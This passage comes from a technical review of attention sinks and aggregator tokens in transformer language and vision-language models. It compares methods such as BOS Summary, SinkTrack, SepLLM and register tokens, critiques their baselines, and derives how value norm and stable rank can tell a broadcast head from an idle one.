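| Gemma 3 12B | Text | 59.07 | 68.03 | 70.78 |

The scores are average accuracy in percent, except that QuAC, one of the four text benchmarks, is scored by word overlap. The averages improved in all six cases. This agreement across models is more convincing than any single gain, since most gains were only one to three points and the standard deviations for BOS Summary over three runs were 0.74 to 1.60 points.

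Llama's gain of 4.66 points is the largest, but it partly reflects a weak baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered Llama's scores on RACE, a reading test, and on QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation. Measured against the better of the two ordinary prompts for each benchmark, the average gain shrinks to about 1.1 points. On QuAC, BOS Summary scored 48.73, below the 51.60 for direct answers.

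The results on image benchmarks were also uneven. BOS Summary had the highest accuracy for all four models on MMStar and on M3CoT, which tests multi-step reasoning. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, BOS Summary was less accurate than direct prompting for Gemma 3 4B (82.76% against 83.94%) and slightly less accurate than chain of thought for Gemma 3 12B.

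Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using 10% of the questions, and tested on the rest. This gives BOS Summary an advantage over a method with fixed settings. But accuracy varied little across much of the network's depth, so the gains probably don't depend on choosing exactly the right layer.

They also fine-tuned three models with and without BOS Summary on the logic benchmark LogiQA and on RACE. BOS Summary improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.69 to 3.07 points, but they ran each comparison only once.

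### The fall in attention to BOS

BOS Summary affects how much attention other positions give to BOS only indirectly. It changes the BOS state, and therefore the key that the queries at those positions were trained to match. Attention to BOS fell in all five settings that Zhu and colleagues measured, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the freed attention went to the image in the Gemma vision-language models, while nearly all of it went to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL-8B.

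This leaves two explanations for the better answers. The models may use the summary in BOS, or they may attend more to the prompt because the sink is weaker. If the weaker sink were the whole explanation, a bigger fall should bring a bigger gain, but Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.36 points over chain-of-thought prompting with a 52-point fall, while Llama gained 4.66 with a 2-point fall.

That comparison is evidence against attention being the only cause, but two models tested on different benchmarks aren't enough to decide the question. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate the two effects. A useful control would be to give BOS the summary of a different prompt. If accuracy rose just as much, the summary's content couldn't be the reason.

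### Lifting the mask in OutRo

OutRo also lifts the mask for sink tokens, but *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports that this change alone gained only 0.09 to 0.25 points in two causal models that process video, sound and text. On AVHBench, which tests whether such models confuse visual and audio input, lifting the mask repeatedly from layer 3 onwards lowered accuracy from 70.91% to 70.67%. Lifting it once, at layer 5, raised accuracy to 71.25%.

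The head outputs at the sink stayed almost the same after the change, so the sink apparently collected very little. This is hard to reconcile with the large changes that Zhu and colleagues found in the BOS state. The length of the first position's residual vector might explain some of the disagreement. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found that it grows from about 20 in the first layer to 594 by layer 5, roughly 14 times the typical length at later positions. An attention update of ordinary size would barely alter such a long vector. But then BOS Summary should work much better in the earliest layers, and its results are nearly flat across depth. The two studies also used different models and inputs, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

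### Writing to the first token from outside

In *SinkTrack*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) also tried to make BOS carry the prompt, but they supplied the content themselves. Their first version averaged the prompt's embeddings, or the features of an image, into one vector and replaced BOS's value vector with it. The models then produced meaningless text, which suggests that they depend on the ordinary BOS value. However, a vector taken from another part of the network might disrupt the models whichever token's value it replaced.

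A milder version mixed the averaged vector into BOS's residual stream. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, doing this in every fifth layer raised accuracy on M3CoT from 43.83% to 60.04%, while doing it in every layer raised it to 51.02%. The final method, SinkTrack, replaces BOS's attention step in every fifth layer with one in which BOS's state provides the query and the features of the image or prompt provide the keys and values. All other tokens attend as usual.

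SinkTrack's large reported gains depend heavily on the baseline. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.83% with SinkTrack, 58.19% with chain-of-thought prompting, and 78.69% with direct prompting. SinkTrack therefore gained 21.6 points over chain-of-thought prompting but only 1.1 points over direct prompting.

Liu and colleagues reported that SinkTrack raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on M3CoT from 44.11% with chain of thought to 66.94%. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model and benchmark, chain of thought alone scored 62.99% and SinkTrack scored 62.68%. Across their six settings, SinkTrack did better than chain of thought on average in three and worse in three. The original gain seems to come largely from a low baseline.

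Unlike BOS Summary, SinkTrack left attention to BOS almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues compared the attention BOS received across layers with and without SinkTrack and found a rank correlation of 0.9985. A rank correlation would stay high even if attention fell by the same proportion everywhere, but the attention curves they plotted for generated tokens also nearly coincide. A weaker sink is therefore unlikely to be the cause of SinkTrack's smaller gains, if those gains are real.

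### Whether unmodified models use this route

In BOS Summary, information about the prompt reaches the first position, which every later token can read, and persists there for many layers. The modest gains in accuracy suggest that the models can make some use of this information, even without training. The first token can therefore carry content about the text to other positions.

An unmodified causal model can't use the first position to pass a summary to other positions, because nothing writes one there. The first position never held a summary during training either, so the model couldn't learn to read one from it. A head in such a model that attends mostly to BOS may still be a broadcast head in the weaker sense, if BOS's fixed value vector is large enough to change the residual stream.

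## Tokens that gather information from what surrounds them

The first token of a causal language model can't gather information from the rest of the text, but a later token, such as a comma, can gather it from the text before it, and any patch in a vision transformer can gather it from other patches. Either could become an aggregator token. To find out whether a token has become one, it helps to test separately whether its state contains information about its surroundings and whether other positions use that information.

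### Why a probe isn't enough

Researchers usually find out what a token's state contains by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the state as input and predicts some property of the text or image. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x_s$, where $x_s$ is the token's residual stream vector and $w$ is a direction fitted to labelled examples. If the probe predicts the property more accurately from this token than from ordinary ones, the token's state holds more accessible information about that property.

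The rest of the network plays no part in this. A head that attends to the token passes on $W_V x_s$, and its value matrix $W_V$ typically reduces a few thousand numbers to about a hundred. If $u$ is a direction for which $W_V u = 0$, then, leaving out normalisation again,

$$W_V (x_s + c\,u) = W_V x_s$$

for any number $c$. A probe could read information along $u$ perfectly while the head passes on none of it. Even if other heads do pass it on, the model may get the same information from other tokens and not need this one.

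To test whether a model uses the information a token has gathered, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output. They can patch the token (replace its state or value vector with one from a different input), ablate it (replace the vector with zeros or an average), or block attention between chosen positions. Some of these experiments show that the token is necessary, while others show only that it is sufficient when other sources of the information are removed.

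### Sentiment at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran such tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are causal. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative words, and one version of it could be computed from only 30 adjectives of each kind. They then studied GPT-2 small on prompts that give an opinion of a film and end with "This movie is". Some heads copied the sentiment to the word "movie" in that last phrase, and later heads read it from both "movie" and the opinion words.

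One experiment tested commas in Pythia 2.8B with stories about two people, such as one who loves parties and one who hates them. Each story ends by naming one of the two, and the model predicts how that person feels about an invitation. The measure was the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". The experiment patched in value vectors from a story with the preferences reversed, and kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't respond by attending elsewhere.

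| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
| Phrase without its comma | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The two partial effects add up to the full one, so about half of the phrase's influence on the answer went through a comma, which has no sentiment of its own. Punctuation mattered more over longer distances. When the phrases ended in periods, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them, and that ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase.

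Tigges and colleagues tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half the drop. The commas' share was smaller for the logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed from every token and by 18%, about a quarter as much, when it was removed only at commas. Removing random directions changed either measure by less than 1%.

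*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the direction has a causal role but argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment. The comma result doesn't depend on whether it does, because Tigges and colleagues also replaced each comma's entire state with the average comma state, and accuracy fell by 19 points, about as much as before.

These commas are aggregator tokens, and other positions use the information they hold, but they needn't be attention sinks. The heads in the party stories attended mainly to the comma after the relevant person's preference, so which comma they attended to depended on the question. A head like this can rely heavily on an aggregator without producing a bright column in its attention matrix.

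### Label words in example prompts

Many prompts contain a few worked examples, such as a review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", before the case the model has to classify. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that label words like "Positive" collect information from their examples in the early layers, and that the final position takes this information from the label words in the later layers. They tested this on two causal models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with four classification tasks.

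To test the collecting step, the researchers blocked attention from the label words to all the words before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing it in the last five had little effect, as did isolating other words chosen at random. The first evidence for the reading step was weaker because it was only a correlation. In the deep layers, the final position's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a model might attend more to a label it already favours.

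Changing the attention gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues learned a scaling factor for the final position's attention to each label word, in every head and layer. Trained on four extra examples per class, these factors raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.90% to 68.64%. Adding the same examples to the prompt instead lowered accuracy to 46.87%.

They also computed the states of certain words with the examples present, then removed the examples and kept only those states. The states of the label words alone weren't enough, so they also kept those of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

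| What the model kept of the examples | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90% | 56.82% |
| States of label and formatting words | 45.04% | 55.59% |
| Text of label and formatting words | 38.77% | 40.83% |
| States of formatting words and random other words | 39.96% | 31.51% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 41.72% | 52.34% |

In GPT-J, the stored states did almost as well as the full examples and 15 points better than the same words without that context, so the states must have held something from the examples. But the best of the 20 random choices came within about three points, so label words are not the only place where GPT-J stores useful information. The study also covered only classification, on two old models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters.

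### Separators that stand in for a segment

If punctuation marks summarise the text before them, a model should still work when it can't attend to most of the words in between. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a causal model, without retraining it. Each token attended only to the first three tokens, the 256 most recent ones, and all earlier separators (punctuation marks and line breaks). The paper compared this method with StreamingLLM, from Xiao and colleagues' study of attention sinks, which keeps only the first and most recent tokens.

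| Tokens available | Share of keys and values stored | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.79% |
| First 3, separators, 256 most recent | 47.36% | 77.18% |
| First 3, 256 most recent | 26.00% | 69.67% |
| First 3, 380 most recent | 47.54% | 70.89% |

Adding the separators recovered 7.5 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, while using the same amount of memory for more recent tokens recovered only 1.2. The advantage was smaller on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the model scored 64.68% with separators, 63.39% with 380 recent tokens and 65.72% with full attention.

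The compression is moderate, because the added separators made up about a fifth of all the tokens on GSM8K and nearly half of the stored tokens. But Chen and colleagues report that keeping separators worked much better than keeping tokens at fixed intervals. With separators, the model could also usually find a single fact hidden in a long text, which StreamingLLM could not do.

These results show that separators are nearly enough when the model has little else to attend to, but not how much an unmodified model relies on them, since it can also attend directly to the words. The patching experiments of Tigges and colleagues give better evidence of this reliance, though only for sentiment.

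Chen and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter Pythia models from scratch with restricted attention. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, full attention gave a perplexity of 34.83 (lower is better). Attention to 64 recent tokens gave 44.03, and adding separators lowered this to 40.08. Separators with 128 recent tokens gave 30.16, better than full attention. Because this restriction forces a model to send distant information through separators during training, the results show that models can learn to do this, not that ordinary training teaches them to.

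### Catch, tag, release

A token in the middle of a text can also be useful to other positions without summarising anything. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, and its value vector adds the same large component, or tag, to each of them. The tagged tokens continue through the residual stream, and a later layer can use the tag to distinguish them from other tokens.

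They illustrate this with a two-layer causal model that averages the numbers after a separator, SEP. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$ and SEP as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. For the sequence 5, 1, SEP, 2, 4 and $s = 100$, the calculation goes as follows:

| Token | 5 | 1 | SEP | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector before layer 1 | (5, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −100) | (2, −1) | (4, −1) |
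| Vector after layer 1 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 99) | (4, 99) |
| Weight from last token in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In layer 1, the attention scores are dot products of these vectors. The token 2 has a score of 100 with SEP but only 11 with the token 5, so practically all its attention goes to SEP. The value matrix drops the first entry and reverses the sign of the second, which gives SEP the value vector (0, 100). The causal mask prevents the numbers before SEP from attending to it, so they never receive the tag. In layer 2, the score is the product of the two tokens' second entries, which is 9,801 for the tagged tokens and 0 for the others. The last token therefore attends equally to 2 and 4 and outputs their average, 3.

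SEP gathers no information in this example. Its value vector is the same for any sequence, and only the set of tokens that receive it changes. SEP is therefore a broadcast sink but not an aggregator token. The next layer still gets input-specific information from it, namely where the second segment begins. The theorem shows that a model with such weights can compute the average as $s$ grows. Zhang, Khan and Papyan also claim that the task requires this mechanism, but the theorem as stated doesn't establish that.

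Their real-model evidence comes from Phi-3 Medium, which is also causal. One head in layer 3 has two sinks, and its outputs cluster by which sink each token attends to. Similar clusters appear in the residual stream at layer 17, so the tag is still readable there, but this doesn't show that later layers use it.

To test whether the model uses these tags, they compressed it by 50% with three methods. OATS preserves the low-rank part of each weight matrix, which they believe causes the sinks. Wanda and SparseGPT don't preserve it, and some sinks disappeared under those methods. All three versions scored about the same on MMLU without worked examples. As they added examples to the prompt, the OATS version did better than the other two, and the SparseGPT version didn't benefit from examples. This fits the idea that tags help separate one example from the next. But compression changes weights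 all over the network, so the models could have lost the ability to benefit from examples for reasons unrelated to sinks.

Tags might also explain part of SepLLM's success. Removing separators removes both any summary they hold and the marks that divide a prompt into segments, and the SepLLM experiments don't distinguish between the two effects.

### Background patches in vision transformers

Darcet and colleagues based their idea of a shared working space on unusual patches in DINOv2, a bidirectional model that learns from images without labels. In its largest version, 2.37% of patches had output vectors with norms above 150, while most had norms below 100. These high-norm patches usually lay in plain background areas and closely resembled their neighbours, so their content was largely redundant. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three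 largest of six model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patches of each kind and, for the classification tasks, on the [CLS] token as well.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Image class (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft type | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
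| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Flower species | 59.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

High-norm patches were also worse for reconstructing their own pixels, with an error of 25.23 against 18.38 for ordinary patches. They had evidently lost local detail and gained information about the whole image, although their advantage over ordinary patches in image classification ranged from 3 points on ImageNet to 74 on cars. The probes are convincing evidence that these patches hold global information, but they can't show whether the model uses it. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model retrieves this information later, but they didn't test this by blocking attention to the patches or changing their contents.

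Their remedy was to add registers to the input, next to the patches and [CLS]. Each register starts as a learned vector, the same for every image. It passes through all the layers but is left out of the final output. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models with four registers each, and the high-norm patches disappeared from all three. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and hardly changed for the others. The clearest benefit was in finding objects without labels. On one benchmark, the score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, but it fell from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP.

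This suggests that the registers took over some function from the patches. It doesn't show which function, because a register could equally well be a harmless place to put surplus attention. Registers can become sinks themselves. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds them to a trained model without retraining.

The later paper *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) agrees that background patches take on information about the whole image, but concludes that registers reduce the high norms without removing the root cause of the artefacts. It attributes the patches' behaviour to training that gives the model no guidance about where the object is. The paper also ranked patches by a score that is often too high for background patches. Removing the top-scoring half had a negligible effect on ImageNet accuracy, so any information those patches held about the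 image's class was probably also available elsewhere.

The definition of "high-norm" also varies. Darcet and colleagues chose their cutoff of 150 by hand for one model, whereas *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% of patches in each model. A percentage cutoff makes different models easier to compare. However, it always produces a high-norm group, even in a model with no outliers, so plotting the norms first is worthwhile.

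### What visual sinks contain in vision-language models

In most vision-language models, a bidirectional vision transformer encodes the image, a small network called a projector converts the result into image tokens, and a causal language model processes these along with the question. Sinks among the image tokens can therefore come from either the vision transformer or the language model. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) distinguishes the two in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Encoder sinks already stand out in the vision transformer, while language-model sinks look ordinary until the language model has processed them. The language-model sinks develop massive activations (entries far larger than the typical entry) in the same vector dimensions as the BOS token.

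Encoder sinks seem to contain information about the main subject of the image. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) passed LLaVA's image tokens through the language model and converted the results to words. They blocked attention to the image tokens so that the tokens couldn't exchange information. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the encoder sinks mostly produced words related to cats or people, and other image tokens produced far fewer such words. This is better evidence than an ordinary probe would give, because the language model's own weights did the decoding, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers a question.

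Choi and colleagues trained probes on images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The probes predicted the number of objects, their colours and shapes, and the size of the largest one. They did better with either kind of sink than with five randomly chosen ordinary tokens, especially in the early and middle layers, and the gap was largest for the number of objects. The information persisted through all the layers of the language model.

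*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that, before the language model's first layer, the tokens that later become its sinks were already nearly identical across images, with a similarity above 0.95. This seems hard to reconcile with the previous result, but both could be right. A probe can pick up small differences between similar vectors, and these tokens can also collect information from earlier image tokens once they are inside the language model.

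A sink may also stay in the same position while its contents change. *SAGE* (2026) found that attention in the early and final layers of a language model falls on nearly the same image regions whatever the question, while attention in the middle layers changes with the question. The regions that get attention regardless of the question could still hold a summary of the scene, since the same summary could be useful for many questions about the picture.

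### Whether the language model uses them

The first intervention results came in 2025, when *See What You Are Told* reported that removing visual sink tokens didn't affect performance, even though they received a lot of attention. It identified those sinks by massive activations in the hidden dimensions typical of the language model's own sinks. Luo and colleagues argue that this criterion overlooks the difference between the language model's sinks and those from the vision encoder, whose large activations are in other dimensions.

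In a test with 600 questions, the language model received either only the encoder sinks or only the remaining image tokens. An image usually has three to five encoder sinks. Questions about simple images mostly concerned the whole scene, and the sinks alone were enough for good results on them. For questions about details in complex images, leaving out the sinks improved the results. The language model can evidently use encoder sinks, but the test doesn't show that it needs them when all the other tokens are present.

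The position of these sinks matters too, because only later tokens can read from them. Luo and colleagues moved them to the front of the image tokens, which improved results in several models without any training. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) instead removes encoder sinks, on the grounds that they have little meaning and displace more useful tokens. It focuses on fine detail in video, where Luo and colleagues also found that sinks interfere.

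Choi and colleagues adjusted the attention instead of removing tokens. In one layer at a time, they multiplied the keys of the encoder sinks by one coefficient and the keys of all other image tokens by another, trying 11 combinations. On questions about fine detail, the best setting raised accuracy by up to 6.49 points. On questions about the overall scene, even the best setting in each group of layers lowered accuracy by 1.87 to 4.27 points. The original balance of attention therefore suits some tasks better than others.

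These gains are optimistic, because Choi and colleagues chose the settings after seeing which ones gave the most correct answers. A small network trained to set the coefficients gained 0.72 points on one benchmark and 2.14 on the other at layer 10, compared with 2.13 and 3.98 for the hand-picked settings. A coefficient of zero sets a token's score to zero but doesn't block the token, which still receives some attention because the exponential of zero is 1. The experiment measures the effect of shifting attention between two groups, not the effect of removing a sink's payload.

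Choi and colleagues say that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a token contains, and the trained network also gives a good example of this. The probes had their largest advantage in counting objects, but on counting questions the network reduced the encoder sinks' coefficient to about 0.05 and gave the other image tokens about 0.95. The two counting tasks were different, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

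Blocking attention between tokens can show which route information takes. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) blocked attention between selected image tokens and the text in LLaVA-1.5-7B, while leaving the selected tokens visible to the other image tokens. Performance fell considerably when the selected tokens had high attention, but hardly changed when they had low attention. High attention can therefore indicate that the model uses a token, but the high-attention group wasn't limited to sinks.

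### Sinks borrowed from the text

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten newer vision-language models and removed the sinks more precisely. An image token counted as a sink if it received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention to the image and lay outside the object the question was about. In all seven models with strong sinks, the keys of these tokens pointed towards the key of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention, while the keys of other image tokens did not. With the average image key subtracted from both, the median cosine similarity between the two keys (1 for identical directions) was 0.95 to 1.00 in four of the models, but only 0.56 to 0.87 in the three Gemma-4 models.

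If $\hat u$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the text sink's key and $m$ is the median of $k_j \cdot \hat u$ over all the image tokens, their edit changes the key of a sink to

$$k_j - (k_j \cdot \hat u - m)\,\hat u$$

The sink then matches the text sink's direction no more than a typical image token does, while its value vector stays the same. In the reverse test, eight random image tokens given the text sink's key received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image.

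The four models with the closer match, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, use full attention. Removing the sinks in these models returned the attention those sinks had received to the text sink and changed accuracy by at most three points. The probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.004 nats). In the layers where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, because their value vectors were small. This is strong evidence that they are no-op sinks.

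It doesn't settle the matter for encoder sinks, because the two studies probably examined mostly different tokens. The encoder sinks that Luo and colleagues measured received only about seven times as much attention as ordinary image tokens, far below the cutoff of 100. The sinks in the newer models also seem to come from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the attention to the image in one and 24% in the other.

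A heat map of attention to the image is unreliable in these four models unless the sinks are removed first. Before the sinks were removed, the image token with the most attention was never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object for 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The object received no more attention than before, but the sinks no longer ranked above it.

The three Gemma-4 models behaved differently. Most of their layers use a sliding window that doesn't reach back to the text sink, and in those layers a few image tokens act as the sink instead. In two of the models, those tokens received 63% and 81% of the attention to the image. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to half of the attention from the question in those layers moved back to the text.

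Unlike the sinks in the other four models, Gemma-4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers. The key edit changed the models' predictions much more (a KL divergence of up to 0.53 nats), but it hardly reduced attention to the sinks, so the value vectors are the better evidence that the model uses them. It is still unclear whether the sinks' large contribution summarizes the scene or is the same for every image, like the contribution from BOS. One could test this by replacing a sink's state with its state from a different image and checking whether the answer changes to match that image.

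## Telling a broadcast head from an idle one by its output

A head that attends mostly to one token may be idle, or it may be sending that token's value vector to every position. Fesser and colleagues distinguish these cases by measuring the length of the sink's value vector relative to those of other tokens and the stable rank of the head's update. The stable rank is close to 1 when the head adds nearly the same vector, up to a scaling factor, at every position. A very short value vector suggests a no-op sink, while a value vector of ordinary length suggests a broadcast sink if the update's stable rank is also near 1.

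### How short a no-op sink's value must be

Suppose every position in some set gives the sink $s$ a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the head's output at those positions is never longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Write the weight at position $i$ as $1-\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is at most $\epsilon$. The output is then

$$o_i = (1-\epsilon_i)\,v_s + r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the contribution of all the other tokens. Their weights add up to $\epsilon_i$, so $r_i$ can't be longer than $\epsilon V_{\max}$. Moving $r_i$ to the other side and taking lengths gives $(1-\epsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert \le \delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$, or

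$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 8$, the bound is $0.5/0.95$, or about 0.53, so the sink's value vector must be less than 7% as long as the longest value vector. With a perfect sink ($\epsilon = 0$), the output is the sink's value vector itself, so the output is zero only if that vector is zero.

The bound weakens quickly as attention spreads out. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is $4.1/0.5 = 8.2$, which is above $V_{\max}$, so it rules out nothing. A head that gives the sink only half its attention could output zero if the other values cancelled a long sink value.

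A short value vector doesn't guarantee a negligible output either. If $v_s$ is zero, the other tokens can still contribute up to $\epsilon V_{\max}$, which is 0.4 in this example and four times $\delta$. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write the output of such a head as

$$o_i = (1 - A_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde A_{ij} v_j$$

where the weights $\tilde A_{ij}$ are the attention to the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. In this form, a no-op sink works like a dimmer. A position that gives it 90% of its attention receives a tenth of what the head would otherwise add.

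### Why broadcasting gives a stable rank near 1

Stack the head's outputs into a matrix $U$ with one row per position. Its stable rank is

$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared lengths of all the rows. The denominator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. If every row is a multiple of one vector, that vector's direction accounts for the whole sum, so the ratio is 1.

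Stacking the equation for $o_i$ in the same way gives

$$U = a_s v_s^{\top} + R$$

where $a_s$ is the sink's column of the attention matrix. Each row of the first term is a multiple of $v_s$, so that term has rank 1. No row of $R$ is longer than $\epsilon V_{\max}$. It follows that

$$\text{sr}(U) \le 1 + \left(\frac{\epsilon V_{\max}}{(1-\epsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert - \epsilon V_{\max}}\right)^2$$

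as long as the denominator is positive. With the same $\epsilon$ and $V_{\max}$ as before and a sink value of length 5.5, the stable rank can't exceed 1.007. With a sink value of length 0.5, the bound is about 29, so it says almost nothing about an idle head.

For a small example, take a sink and four other tokens whose value vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. Let each of the four positions give the sink 0.9 of its attention and keep 0.1 for itself. If the sink's value is zero, the head's outputs at these positions are

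$$U_{\text{no-op}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries add up to 0.04, and no direction accounts for more than 0.01, so the stable rank is 4. Now give the sink a value vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others:

$$U_{\text{broadcast}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

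The squared entries now add up to 3.28, and one direction accounts for 3.25 of that. The stable rank is 1.01.

### Why both measurements are needed

Changing where the remaining attention goes, or how much of it there is, shows how each measurement can mislead on its own.

| Weight on the sink | Length of the sink's value | Rest of the attention goes to | Length of each output | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
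| 0.9 | 0 | The position itself | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | One shared token | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | The position itself | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | The position itself | 0.71 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the head is nearly idle, but its stable rank is exactly 1 because its small outputs all point the same way. Stable rank ignores size, so dividing every output by a thousand wouldn't change it. The same problem appears in the earlier four-token example, where the stable rank is 1.08 with the near-zero sink value and 1.00 with the large one. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has no sink, but its stable rank is also 1 because every position receives the same average.

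The last row shows why an ordinary value norm isn't enough to identify a head that only broadcasts. Half of what each position receives is shared and half is specific to that position, so the head is doing more than broadcasting. Measuring the stable rank is mainly useful for weaker sinks, because when nearly all the attention goes to a sink with an ordinary value norm, the bound above already forces the stable rank close to 1.

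A sink that sends a summary of the input and a sink that sends the same vector for every input can have identical value norms and stable ranks, so neither measurement shows what a sink sends. To tell the two apart, you have to compare the sink's value vector across inputs.

### Adding the same vector keeps positions apart

A low-rank update may sound like a threat to the differences between positions, especially since stacked attention layers without residual connections and feed-forward blocks are known to make all positions converge. But the low rank belongs to the update and not to the residual stream. If a head adds $c\,v_s$ to every position, the mean over positions also moves by $c\,v_s$, and so

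$$(x_i + c\,v_s) - (\bar x + c\,v_s) = x_i - \bar x$$

Every position stays exactly as far from the mean and from every other position as before. If the weights on the sink vary between positions, these distances can change along the direction of $v_s$. Fesser and colleagues proved that the resulting increase in variance is small when the weights are nearly equal.

Adding the same vector to every position preserves the differences between positions but can sharply raise their cosine similarity. For example, adding (0, 10) to both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) leaves the distance between them at 2 but raises their cosine similarity from −1 to 0.98. The next layer normalises the length of each vector before using it, and at length 1 the two vectors are only 0.2 apart. A large shared component can therefore make differences harder for the next layer to detect. Subtracting the mean over positions before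 computing similarities avoids mistaking this effect for a loss of information.

### A task that requires a head to do nothing

Fesser and colleagues designed two artificial tasks, each requiring one of the mechanisms, and examined what the trained models learned. Both models are small, and every position can attend to every other, as in a vision transformer.

In the first task, conditional suppression, a single attention head with no feed-forward block receives 32 random vectors of 64 entries each. The head must output zero at each position where the vector lies on one side of a fixed plane, and reproduce the vector everywhere else. About half the vectors fall on each side, so a head that was always idle would fail.

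The head could have produced zeros by spreading its attention so that the values cancelled. In all the runs, it instead learned to send the positions that needed a zero to a single token whose value norm approached zero. The product of its query and key matrices also developed one dominant singular value, which was missing in a control model that never had to output zero. This fits a construction in which the sink's score is

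$$\frac{\lambda_i\,\sigma\,\gamma_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how strongly position $i$ has the feature that calls for a zero, $\sigma$ is the strength of the query–key interaction along that feature, and $\gamma_s$ is the length of the sink's residual vector. A model can make the sink dominate the softmax by increasing either $\sigma$ or $\gamma_s$. A large $\gamma_s$ resembles the massive activations found in real models.

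The sink formed fastest when the target was zero at about half of the positions, and more slowly when it was zero at far fewer. Requiring the head only to shrink its output had a similar effect, so the target didn't have to be exactly zero.

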